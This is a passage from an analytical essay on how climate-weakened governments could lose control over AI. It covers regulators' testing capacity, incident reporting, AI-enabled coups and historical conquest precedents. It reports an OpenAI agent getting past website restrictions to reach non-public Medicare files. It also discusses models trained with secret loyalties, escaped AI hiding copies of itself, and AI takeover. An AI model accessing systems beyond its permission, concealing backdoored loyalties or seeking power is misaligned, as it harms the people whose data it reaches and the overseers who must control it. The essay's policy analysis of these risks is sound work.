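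Survivors of a collapse could, then, keep using their existing AI for perhaps a decade. They could improve it somewhat with better software, but without new chips they would struggle to train anything much larger. The danger would depend mainly on how capable the last models built before the collapse were. Systems at the level the AI Futures Project expects by 2028 could still help a militia plan attacks or a regional governor watch his rivals, as long as there was electricity to run them.

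## What a weakened state would stop doing to keep AI under control

Climate damage can weaken control over AI only by interrupting something that governments actually do. Much of what they do is recent, and some of it hardly exists outside a few capitals. Six public tasks bear on loss of control, and each uses a different kind of capacity:

- Setting and enforcing rules for developers takes lawyers, engineers and courts that work.
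- Testing models takes scarce specialists, compute and access to a model before its release.
- Detecting and answering incidents takes staff who recognise a warning and know whom to call.
- Defending networks takes money to replace old systems and people to repair the rest.
- Reaching international agreements takes diplomats, ways of checking what the other side does, and leaders with time to negotiate.
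- Keeping essential services able to run without AI takes spare equipment and workers who can still do the job by hand.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes control in terms borrowed from safety engineering. A controller, such as the operator of a power station, keeps a system within safe limits. The operator loses control by following bad instructions, misunderstanding the system, getting no signal from the sensors or acting too late. Governments can fail in the same ways. A regulator that doesn't test AI models understands them poorly, and one that receives no incident reports gets no signal when something goes wrong.

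Barrett and colleagues also repeat the *International AI Safety Report*'s distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines the people overseeing it, and passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing it properly. An exhausted government would contribute directly to passive loss of control, and its weaker oversight would also be easier for an AI system to undermine.

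### Enforcing rules on developers

The European Union has the broadest legal powers of any democratic government over frontier developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office had only about 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on other things. If an office like this lost a dozen engineers, the law would stay the same, but developers would soon notice that nobody was reading their safety reports closely.

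The pandemic showed how an emergency can interrupt this kind of work. The US Government Accountability Office counted three American inspections of foreign drug factories between March and October 2020, compared with more than 600 during the same months in each of the two previous years. The US Environmental Protection Agency said it did not expect to fine companies that missed routine pollution monitoring because of the pandemic. The EU postponed new safety rules for medical devices by a year. Both the United States and the EU still had the money and legal authority to carry on as usual.

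However, Covid-19 interrupted inspections partly because travel could spread the disease, and a drought would not stop an official in Brussels from reading a developer's documents. Disasters would not necessarily take many people away from AI work either. After three major hurricanes in 2017, the US disaster agency FEMA borrowed more than 2,000 staff from other federal bodies, roughly one in a thousand of the government's about two million civilian employees.

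A long climate emergency would more likely weaken AI oversight through its effects on budgets and hiring. Government engineers who understand frontier models can earn several times their salary at the companies they regulate, and many would leave if the government froze pay for years to cover flood repairs.

AI oversight is cheap, though. Australia gave its AI Safety Institute A$30 million, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. That is about one 25,000th of what the federal government spends in a year. A government under severe financial strain could still afford that if ministers wanted it, but they could also abolish the institute without many voters noticing.

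### Testing models

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government body that regularly evaluates the most powerful models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. In September 2026 it lost access to some of them, though its staff and budget had not shrunk. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, and the institute's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had been given access. Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their next models from the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

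The American government reversed its request in October, according to *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* in The Business Times. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The episode suggests that, outside the United States and China, a shortage of skilled staff is not always what limits testing. A British government weakened by climate damage might employ fewer testers, but a phone call from Washington could stop their work sooner. The world would still lose some protection if the institute declined. Suppose two institutes each miss a dangerous ability three times in ten. If their errors are independent, both miss it only about one time in eleven. In practice they use similar methods and would often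 miss the same things, so the second institute adds less protection than this calculation implies.

### Detecting and answering incidents

Australia provides the best-documented example of how a capable state handles an AI incident. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines as part of an internal test when it got past the restrictions on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and reached some non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

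The government did not know about the intrusion until OpenAI told it. OpenAI had also missed it at first, and found it only when reviewing billions of test and training runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. It took another 29 days to notify the government, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, which officials checked once a day. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days later.

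During those nine days, officials confirmed the weakness, took the website offline and called in the country's signals intelligence agency. When a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had contacted the AI Safety Institute, the head of security at the agency running the website said no, because staff had first worked on verifying and containing the problem. That order was reasonable, but it meant the website had been offline for four days before officials involved the institute, whose job was to ask why an AI system had behaved this way. An overloaded government might never investigate that question.

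OpenAI first told the Australian government about the intrusion 84 days after it happened, and the news reached the prime minister's office 9 days later. If a weaker government had taken three times as long to pass the news on, the total delay would have risen from 93 days to 111, or by about a fifth. At present, a decline in state capacity would barely affect how long such incidents stay hidden, because even capable states depend on companies to disclose them.

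The officials also depended on OpenAI to explain what the agent had done, and had to wait several days for a call with its security team in San Francisco. A minister's adviser learned from news reports that OpenAI had a timetable for publishing such cases, and asked whether this one was on it. OpenAI published six other cases on 16 September, but not the Australian one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

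A government could cut the 29 days between discovery and notification by making prompt reporting a legal duty. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, calls for an initial report within five days of a developer learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Australia had no such duty. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome one and acknowledged that notification was at their discretion.

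The Australian government plans to pass a law in 2027 and set up a regulator that could impose large penalties. Some details are still open. The prime minister promised mandatory reporting, but the underlying recommendation was only that the government "consider" it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Less than a year earlier, the government's national AI plan had dropped proposals for mandatory rules.

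A climate emergency could do more harm to these plans than to the inbox. A new regulator needs time in parliament, a budget and qualified people. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has already asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" Most of the safeguards a climate-stricken government would lack in 2050 may not exist yet, and repeated emergencies could prevent it from ever creating them.

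### Defending networks and doing without AI

The Medicare statistics website was an old system, and the minister responsible has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected one. Old software is easy to neglect when money is short, because replacing it costs a lot now and the benefit is preventing a possible future attack.

AI also finds weaknesses faster than people can repair them. In October 2026, the Australian government had to take several websites offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a common programming language. Two British pilot projects used AI to find more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government systems, and officials there are trying to fix them faster.

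A modest loss of staff can have a large effect on this work. Suppose a government discovers 100 weaknesses a month and can repair 110, so the queue stays short. If it loses a fifth of its technicians, it can repair only 88, and the queue grows by 12 a month for as long as the shortage lasts. After three years there are more than 400 unrepaired weaknesses, any of which could let in an AI system or a person using one.

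Governments sometimes move network defenders to other work. The US agency that protects civilian government networks lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and that October Bloomberg reported that its parent department, Homeland Security, had reassigned some cybersecurity staff to immigration enforcement. A run of disasters could cause similar transfers, since the department also includes FEMA, the federal disaster agency. But this example also counts against the climate argument, because the United States reduced its network defences by political choice while it had ample capacity.

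If defences fail, a country needs to be able to run its essential services without the affected systems. The same ability matters for keeping AI under control, because people can safely switch off an AI system only if they can manage without it. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015, engineers drove to the substations and restored supply by hand within hours. After criminals disabled the computers of Ireland's health service in 2021, hospitals used pen and paper, and full recovery took about four months.

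Both countries had workers who remembered how to do the job without computers. Such skills fade as people retire, and managers tend to cancel drills when staff are busy with real emergencies. A utility that brought in AI to get through a labour shortage might find ten years later that nobody could run the network without it. But disasters also give workers practice at working when the usual systems are down, as when electricity workers rebuild lines after a storm every summer.

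### Agreements between governments

In September 2026, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A few officials with technical knowledge and direct access to the leadership could staff such a channel, so only a government close to collapse would be unable to spare them.

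American officials can warn China about a US AI system only after its developer has discovered the problem and told them. If that took 84 days, as it did with Australia, the warning could be useless. A more ambitious agreement, such as a limit on training runs, would require each government to inspect its own companies and let the other side check the results. If either government became too weak to enforce its promises, the other could not rely on them.

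Emergencies can also delay negotiations, as when governments postponed the 2020 UN climate conference by a year because of Covid-19. Climate damage might also worsen relations by causing disputes over food exports or migrants, although the United States and China already distrust each other over Taiwan and trade. A shared disaster could occasionally lead governments to cooperate. Neither effect has been large enough historically to predict with confidence.

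### Letting AI make the decisions

A government short of staff might also use AI to fill the gaps. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues give reasons to expect the kind of gradual loss of control that Bales describes. States serve people partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. As AI takes over more of this work, people lose the leverage that came from being needed. Changes in one area then speed up changes in others. For example, companies that grow rich by replacing workers can lobby for laws that favour further replacement.

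Climate damage could make a government hand work over to AI sooner than it otherwise would. After a flood, an office with half its posts vacant might let an AI system decide which claims to pay or which districts get food first. This could help victims, who might otherwise wait months. Control weakens later, when nobody in the office can check the decisions or take the work back. In *هل تفوّق الذكاء الاصطناعي على التغير المناخي في تهديد البشرية بالفناء؟*, Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, tells Chico Harlan about a similar end point, in which people automate more and more until the whole system runs itself, and then something goes wrong.

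There is little direct evidence of climate damage causing states to stop overseeing automated systems. The closest examples come from governments trying to save money. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used an automated calculation to claim back welfare payments, with far less human checking than before. The method was unlawful, and the government had to refund hundreds of thousands of wrongly claimed debts. Robodebt used a simple formula, not AI, but it shows how saving on staff can remove human checks. It also shows how a working state can recover. Lawyers challenged the scheme in court, journalists reported on it, and a royal commission later investigated the officials responsible. In a country where those institutions had decayed, the scheme might have continued for much longer.

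Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out this kind of correction, which could slow or reverse it. He also argues that they treat the public as onlookers. He thinks a smooth transition to rule by AI is unlikely, because people have repeatedly organised against disruptive technology. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than weavers were.

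Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The EU's strong tradition of workers' rights and social security could soften the effects of lost jobs, and in China the Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. This makes permanent disempowerment everywhere at once less likely than Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

The criticism is persuasive but incomplete, because resistance does not always succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only short-lived effects, and he describes how early choices can become hard to reverse. For instance, Britain set a standard railway gauge by law in 1846, and rebuilding the network to a different width would soon have been prohibitively expensive. An AI system installed temporarily during a flood could similarly become hard to remove once the people it replaced had found other jobs.

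Climate damage could strengthen or weaken the resistance Jedlička expects. A government that cannot afford unemployment benefits will face angrier workers, but they may be too busy finding food to campaign about AI. A weak government is also worse at suppressing workers who do resist. Britain sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, and a state without reliable troops could not have protected the machines as well. A weaker state would therefore sometimes make disempowerment by AI less likely.

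### Competition for attention

Even a government that keeps its staff and money may run out of attention. *Derailment risk* (Laurie Laybourn, Joseph Evans and James Dyke, 2023) describes how this could happen to climate policy. Floods, food shortages and the political conflicts they cause draw attention and resources away from cutting emissions. Emissions then stay higher and cause more damage, which draws away still more attention. This cycle could knock the transition to a sustainable economy off course, a danger the paper calls "derailment risk".

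Climate emergencies could also derail AI policy by reducing attention to AI for as long as they last. Derailment is so worrying for climate policy because neglecting emissions makes the next flood more likely, which leads to more neglect. Neglecting AI could start a similar spiral only if poorly controlled AI added to a country's emergencies, for instance through attacks on its electricity network.

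In autumn 2026, people mostly complained that AI was drawing attention away from climate change, rather than the reverse. Harlan reported that Leah Stokes, a professor of environmental politics, had written that AI was taking all of our attention while climate change was already killing people. Ord told Harlan that AI was the greater danger to human survival. Before Trump and Xi met, Harlan reported that they would probably discuss AI safety but not climate change, although their countries are the two largest emitters of greenhouse gases.

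In *The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine*, Prideaux (2026) describes a gathering where some people worried about friends they could not reach after the floods in Nepal, while others excitedly discussed a meme about AI wiping out humanity. In the Indian newspaper Mint, Bhattacharya and Bera call the estimates of AI risk mathematically unscientific, but accept that odds of 10 to 25 per cent should be taken seriously.

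These complaints suggest that the two subjects compete, though they are not measurements. Research on the pandemic supports a limited version of this idea. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, found that people paid less attention to climate change during the pandemic but did not worry about it less. If the same holds for AI, a climate emergency would push it off front pages and ministerial agendas without making people worry about it less.

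Public and political attention probably matters more for creating safeguards than for running them. An inspector with a fixed budget can keep working while newspapers cover floods. But the Australian government promised a regulator within two months of revealing an incident that did little harm, and the prime minister had raised the incident in New York during the UN General Assembly. He would have had far less time for it if bushfires had been burning around Sydney.

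### Whether weakness in poor countries matters

All of these examples come from rich countries, but climate change is most likely to overwhelm governments in poor ones. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China. Somalia and South Sudan train no frontier models and inspect none, so if either government collapsed, developers would face just as many inspections as before. This is the most serious problem with the climate argument, and it has no good answer for most of the six tasks.

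In the United States, too, political choice limits oversight more than a lack of capacity does. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety rules, although The Business Times reports that his new AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents. A government that used only a third of its AI oversight capacity could lose half of that capacity without having to do any less. Climate damage would limit oversight only if the government decided to do much more or the losses were very large.

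Weakness elsewhere would still matter in a few circumstances. For example, people could run dangerous AI in places where nobody enforces the law. A thief could take a copy of a trained model to a country whose police have stopped functioning. In Myanmar, a computer-based criminal industry has thrived where the state has lost control. Since the 2021 coup, large fraud compounds with victims all over the world have grown up near the Thai border under the protection of armed groups. They use satellite internet, and many switched to generators when Thailand cut off their electricity in 2025.

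Running a frontier model takes much better hardware than running a fraud compound, however, and the poorest countries have few suitable data centres. A middle-income country whose police and courts had broken down but whose power stations still worked would be a more useful base. Poorly defended computers are a problem at any income level. An AI system that had escaped its developer could use them to hide copies of itself or attack targets in stronger countries, and local authorities might lack the staff to respond even if warned.

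AI infrastructure is also spreading to hotter places. OpenAI and its partners are building a very large data centre complex in Abu Dhabi. The United Arab Emirates is rich and well governed, but it imports most of its food and desalinates most of its drinking water. If a crisis weakened its government, American rules would still bind the American companies involved, but local police would have to guard the buildings and chips. The owners could shut the site down remotely only if they still controlled its systems.

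Countries without frontier developers can also help keep AI under control. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply essential parts of the chip industry and could make exports conditional on safety. Britain and the EU provide tests and rules that the American government may not. These countries are among the least likely to collapse, but the chip suppliers' influence depends on being able to refuse a large customer. A government desperate for export revenue after several bad harvests might drop those conditions.

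Finally, collapse in a poor country could affect the United States and China through war. If a failing state had nuclear weapons, as Pakistan does, or bordered China, as Myanmar does, the crisis could occupy the presidents and security advisers who would also have to respond to an AI emergency. It could also frighten both governments, even though they were still strong, into deploying military AI before they had tested it properly.

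## How disasters concentrate power and what AI would add

Disasters concentrate power in two ways. A government can take emergency powers and keep them after the emergency ends, or rivals can overthrow a government that the disaster has weakened. Neither requires society to collapse, and most of the evidence comes from states that kept functioning.

### Storms and autocracy on islands

The best evidence that a disaster can make a government more autocratic comes from islands. A storm rarely damages all of a large country, so its effect on national politics is hard to detect, but a hurricane can cross most of Haiti or Fiji. In *Storm Autocracies*, Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu (2022) therefore studied island countries between 1950 and 2020. Of the 47 in their data, 35 had at least one storm in that time and 12, including Iceland and Singapore, had none. They measured democracy by the Polity2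 score, which runs from −10 (complete autocracy) to 10 (mature democracy).

The researchers tested whether a country's score fell after a storm, relative to its own long-term trend and to what was happening on other islands in the same year. This method, called difference-in-differences, helps because stormy islands may differ from calm ones for many other reasons, such as their colonial history. Hurricanes, like El Niño, occur regardless of what a government does, so a consistent fall is probably an effect of the storms. Rahman told Grist that he and his co-authors believe theirs is the first paper to draw a causal connection between natural disasters and autocratic leadership.

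In the year after a major storm, the score fell by about 0.7 points, or 3.5 per cent of the 20-point scale. The fall was 4.25 per cent using an index based on wind, air pressure and the storms' number and tracks over land. The effect lasted six or seven years. The paper also reports a cumulative fall of 24 to 26 per cent, which is the sum of the shortfalls in successive years. The larger of its two totals is 5.4 points, or a little under 0.8 points a year over seven years. An island would end up about 5 points lower only if it had a typical storm year every year.

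Rahman and colleagues explain the fall as an exchange of relief for submission. In their model, the government first chooses whether to provide relief and whether to act autocratically while doing so. Citizens then decide whether to rebel. People who get no help have good reason to rebel, and putting down a rebellion costs a democratic government more than an autocratic one, which has invested more in its army. The government therefore does best by paying for relief while acting autocratically, which citizens tolerate because they are receiving food and shelter.

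Their model case is the Dominican Republic in 1930. Three and a half weeks after Rafael Trujillo became president, a hurricane killed about 2,000 people in Santo Domingo. Congress suspended constitutional guarantees and let him take any measures needed to handle the crisis. He organised relief quickly but kept the country under martial law until 1934. By then he had silenced the opposition or driven it underground, and he dominated the country until he was assassinated in 1961. But Trujillo already commanded the army before the hurricane, and his men had terrorised voters in the election that made him president. He would probably have become a dictator anyway.

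Some of the data fit the idea of an exchange. Political rights, as scored by Freedom House, got worse after major storms, and once the researchers accounted for this, storms had no further measurable effect on the Polity2 score. Disaster aid from abroad rose in storm years, and islands had fewer political rights in years when they received more of it. Ordinary development aid was associated with more rights. The researchers also cite work from India in which voters punished ruling parties for bad weather, but less so when the government responded vigorously. But nobody has observed the exchange itself, and a president with soldiers already on the streets may restrict protest without offering anything in return.

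The effect does not appear outside island countries. In coastal countries, the estimated change after a major storm was almost zero, and in landlocked ones it was positive but not statistically significant. Across all countries combined, scores fell with the share of people whose homes the storms had destroyed, but not with the share killed. By that estimate, a storm would have to make a tenth of the population homeless to lower the score by about half a point, whereas Hurricane Katrina drove around 0.4 per cent of Americans from their homes.

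The paper's title also overstates its results. The paper calls Haiti, Fiji and the Philippines "storm autocracies", but island countries score higher for democracy on average than other countries. Japan has typhoons every year and remains a stable democracy.

Research on other climate shocks reaches similar conclusions, with less certainty about the cause. Beacham, Hafner-Burton and Schneider (2024), in *Climate Change, Political Conflict, and Democratic Resilience*, find that repeated shocks reduce the quality of democracy because they increase unrest and governments respond with repression. Cerkez (2025), in *Extreme Weather Events and the Support for Democracy*, used surveys of 129,002 people in 16 African countries and found that drought reduced support for democracy only among people exposed to autocratic systems, who may also have joined fewer demonstrations. Drought may therefore do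 more to keep existing autocrats in power than to create new ones.

### Emergency powers and how governments use them

Most governments already have the legal means to take more power after a disaster. Nine out of ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, and at least 137 countries had a state of emergency at some point between 1985 and 2014, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*

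The two economists had earlier asked, in *Emergencies* (2021), whether such provisions help governments cope with disasters. Contrary to their expectations, the more advantages a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died in natural disasters of similar severity. In a post on Verfassungsblog (2020), a website about constitutional law, they concluded that governments seem to use the extra powers for their own benefit and not to save lives. That conclusion may be premature, because they judged severity by the number of people affected, and countries that give presidents sweeping powers may also have flimsier houses and worse hospitals, which would raise the death toll. In the paper, they call the use of disasters as a pretext only the most plausible of several explanations.

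*Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, by Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, examined 853 declarations of emergency and classed 115 of them, about 13 per cent, as unlawful. Governments broke the law more often after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and autocracies did so more often than democracies. When governments were responding to domestic events, a recession also made an unlawful declaration more likely. A drought that causes a recession and then riots is therefore a more dangerous occasion for emergency rule than a hurricane.

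The pandemic reversed part of this pattern. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found in *Covid and the Constitution* that unlawful emergencies were then substantially more likely in democracies, and that the risk was higher where the rule of law was better. One possible reason is that a dictator who can already ban gatherings doesn't need to break the law to do it, while a government under strict rules can easily break them when it acts in a hurry.

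An unlawful emergency may still be short, and most governments gave up their pandemic powers within a few years. The danger that matters here is emergency power that lasts, and Hungary comes closer to that. Its constitution allowed the government to rule by decree in a "state of danger", which its drafters intended for natural disasters and industrial accidents. Viktor Orbán's government used this provision during the pandemic. In 2022 parliament amended the constitution to add war in a neighbouring country as grounds, and the government declared a new state of danger over the war in Ukraine as the old one was about to end.

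### Hot years, bad harvests and coups

Disasters can also remove rulers from power. Economists who compared hot and ordinary years in the same countries since 1950 found that, in poor countries, an extra 1°C nearly doubled the annual chance of an irregular change of leader, such as a coup, from 4.5 to 8.9 per cent. They found no such effect in rich countries, and even in poor ones the heat did not make wars significantly more likely to start. In the tropics, where temperatures vary little from year to year, 1°C is a large departure from normal.

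Rain and storms do not have this effect. Other researchers used the same record of leaders, for 1950 to 2010, and found that neither drought nor flooding significantly affected coups and revolutions, although floods led to more changes of leader through regular means such as elections. Rahman and colleagues looked for extra coups after storms and found none. Research covering several kinds of disaster found only marginal effects on political instability, most of which depended on how resilient a country's institutions already were.

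If heat does cause coups, the most likely reason is lost income. But researchers have long disagreed about whether poor growth leads to coups, and *Economic growth and coup attempts* (Krishnarajan) lists studies on both sides. Growth figures for poor countries are unreliable, and fear of a coup can itself slow growth. *Revisiting Economic Shocks and Coups* (Kim 2016) tried to avoid both problems by using only the part of growth explained by rainfall and temperature. When the weather cut growth by 6 to 8 percentage points, the chance of a coup attempt rose by 9 to 11 points. A simple comparison of growth and coups gave a rise of 0.08 to 0.6 points.

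The large gap between the two methods is a reason for caution. Bad data may have hidden a big effect, as Kim thinks. But the weather may also provoke coups in ways that barely show up in national income, such as by raising the price of bread in the capital. If so, his method would attribute too much to growth.

*When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) tested 66 proposed causes of coups in more than three million regressions, using monthly data from 164 countries. Most had no consistent link to coups, but slow economic growth did, as did previous coups and other political violence.

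They describe the plotters' decision with a formula. Let p be the chance of success, B the payoff if the coup succeeds and C the payoff, normally negative, if it fails. Plotters should go ahead if

p × B + (1 − p) × C

is greater than what they get by doing nothing. Suppose that success is worth 100 to them, failure −300 and doing nothing 0. They then need a better than 75 per cent chance of success. If the economy has shrunk for good and holding office is worth only 50, they need better than 86 per cent.

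Kim also found that lasting shocks, which he measured through oil prices, had little effect on coups, perhaps because they make a country less worth ruling. Global warming is a lasting shock that also brings many short ones, so a single failed harvest might set off a coup even if decades of slow decline would not.

Protests also help coup plotters coordinate. Each plotter risks his life if the others stay in barracks, but when crowds fill the capital, every officer can see that the ruler has lost support and knows that the other officers can see it too. Gerling (2017), in *Riots and the Window of Opportunity for Coup Plotters*, found that urban protests related to rainfall made coup attempts more likely in 39 sub-Saharan African countries.

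Yet the same pressure can also spread power. Rahman and colleagues cite research on sub-Saharan Africa in which democracy scores rose, and transitions to democracy became more likely, after poor rains reduced incomes. Rulers who face hungry crowds sometimes agree to hold elections. Storms on islands and droughts in Africa thus seem to have pushed politics in opposite directions, and it is unclear which pattern a much hotter world would follow.

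### Why AI could make cooperation unnecessary

Rulers and plotters have always needed other people to cooperate. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers avoided using force, citizens blocked their way, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down. Martial law lasted about six hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the citizens' resistance and the passive conduct of the soldiers and police.

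Rulers depend on soldiers and officials, who might refuse to help them seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection if it could do these people's work and also surpass the best human experts in skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. The paper suggests that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to attempt such a coup, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

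*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three routes. Plotters could subvert an army that already relies on AI, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or elected leaders could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Emergency powers would most help the last route, which Davidson calls autocratisation.

There are at least two objections to this argument. First, even a clever AI system cannot occupy a parliament without machines to do it, so until armies have automated much of their work, plotters will still need thousands of drivers, mechanics and riflemen, any of whom could refuse. This need for people could delay the danger by many years. Second, opponents of a coup would also have AI, and could use it to uncover the plot or defend their networks. This objection is weaker because it assumes that the best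 systems are widely available, which may not be true.

### Whether climate stress would add to the danger

Davidson and his co-authors name three risk factors, and climate stress does not affect them equally.

One thing AI could add is a workforce loyal only to the person at the top. Officials and soldiers have consciences and colleagues, and in many countries they swear an oath to the constitution, all of which can lead them to refuse orders. A developer could instead build a system that obeys whoever heads the institution. Disasters could well raise this risk, because governments in a hurry relax their purchasing rules. By the end of July 2020, the British government had awarded more than £10 billion of pandemic contracts without competition. A ministry that bought automated guards or patrol drones in the same way might never check whose orders they would refuse. Disasters also lead governments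 to deploy troops at home, as the United States did after Hurricane Katrina. But a state paying for flood repairs has less money for drones.

Another risk factor is secret loyalty, in which someone at an AI developer trains a model to behave normally in every test but serve that person at a critical moment. Climate change has almost no bearing on whether anyone does this. Climate damage to public finances could leave fewer experts to look for hidden loyalties, but so far political decisions have restricted government testing more than staff shortages have.

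The remaining one is exclusive access, where a few people control capabilities that nobody else has. Climate damage could make this worse through shortages. If floods or power cuts reduced the supply of new chips, companies that already owned large data centres would gain an advantage over those still trying to build them. A government that rations electricity in an emergency can decide whose computers stay on. A president could keep his own data centre running and disconnect his rivals', and judges might hesitate to interfere while hospitals were short of power. This is conjecture, and a shortage could also hold back the leading developer and let others catch up.

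Emergencies may also make the remedies harder to apply. Davidson and colleagues want governments to oversee frontier projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that AI with a single hidden loyalty could not control everything. Using several suppliers costs more, and their systems take longer to connect, so officials trying to feed hungry people would be tempted to choose whichever supplier could deliver first.

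### A hypothetical case, from drought to automated police

A hypothetical middle-income republic of 40 million people gets half of its electricity from dams and holds fairly free elections. AI systems that can do most office and security work are on sale, and its government already uses a few.

A two-year drought can raise food prices, cause power cuts every evening, and bring crowds into the capital. There is evidence that bad weather increases unrest, although the average effect is small and many countries get through worse droughts peacefully.

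The president declares a ninety-day state of emergency, bans large gatherings, and has the army deliver food. This is the best-supported step because governments frequently declare emergencies. Most such declarations are lawful.

Relief arrives on time and the president becomes popular. Parliament renews the emergency four times, and he postpones an election. The evidence for this outcome is mixed. The storm study found a similar loss of political rights, but only on islands, and the African research suggests that a drought could just as easily have forced him to give way.

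During a disaster, a ministry might buy an AI system to allocate food and electricity, which would require an up-to-date register of every household. The police could then ask to use the register, and the system might soon be planning patrols and recommending arrests. Governments already use AI for parts of this work, including surveillance, and rationing gives them an honest reason to collect the data. The idea that disasters speed up the move from relief to policing is still a guess.

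In the fourteenth month, the supreme court rules that the emergency is unlawful, and several generals announce that they will obey the court. In the past, a president in this position would often have had to resign, but this one stays in power because he has armed drones and automated guards that take orders only from his office. This step is pure conjecture, since no ruler has held a country against his own army with machines. Armies use drones in large numbers, but people still supply and repair them.

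The story could go differently at almost any point. The rains might return, or an ambitious colonel might use the protests to remove the president in the first summer. The most serious difficulty is that a country like this would probably rent its AI from an American or Chinese company. The company could switch the system off when the court ruled, or its government could order it to. If neither did, the president would depend on foreigners instead of his own generals.

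Someone who used AI to seize power would also depend on it. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argued that such a person would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems, which have aims of their own, to take power. The plotter has to trust the AI with force and cannot easily use people to keep it in check. The same commenter accepted that if AI systems took over a country and then handed it to the person who had given the order, this would be some evidence that they follow orders, but it would come too late to help anyone else.

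### Why a strained state is enough

A collapse would hinder the president. He needs tax revenue to pay for the drones, a power grid to run the data centre, engineers to maintain both and an administration that can register 40 million people. A collapsed state could provide none of these. He needs only a plausible emergency from the climate, and a small disaster would be enough. The main disaster database in the storm study includes any storm that killed at least ten people or affected at least a hundred.

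This makes the route from climate damage to power concentration shorter than the one through weakened oversight of AI developers. It could also operate in the 2030s, long before warming threatens the survival of any large state. But if a modest emergency is enough, climate change is only one of many sources. Wars, terrorist attacks and epidemics would serve equally well, and Yoon declared martial law without any disaster, by claiming that "anti-state forces" threatened the country. In the United States, dozens of declared national emergencies are already in force, most of them as the legal basis for foreign sanctions, so a president who wanted emergency powers would not have to wait for a natural disaster.

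## What past conquests after famine and epidemic show

An AI system seizing power on its own would be more like a small foreign force than a president or general who already belongs to the state, because it would start with no territory, taxes or legal authority in the country. Small foreign forces have sometimes conquered large societies soon after an epidemic or a famine, so past conquests are the closest evidence on whether a society struck by disaster is easier to take over.

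### Kokotajlo's three conquerors

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares an AI takeover with three early sixteenth-century campaigns. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean to control its trade.

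Kokotajlo concludes that a small group can occasionally conquer a large region with a tiny share of the world's resources, little knowledge of the place, and technology and cunning only somewhat better than its enemies'. The group need not be united, since Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. An AI system might therefore not need godlike powers to take over. Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers then becoming the real rulers.

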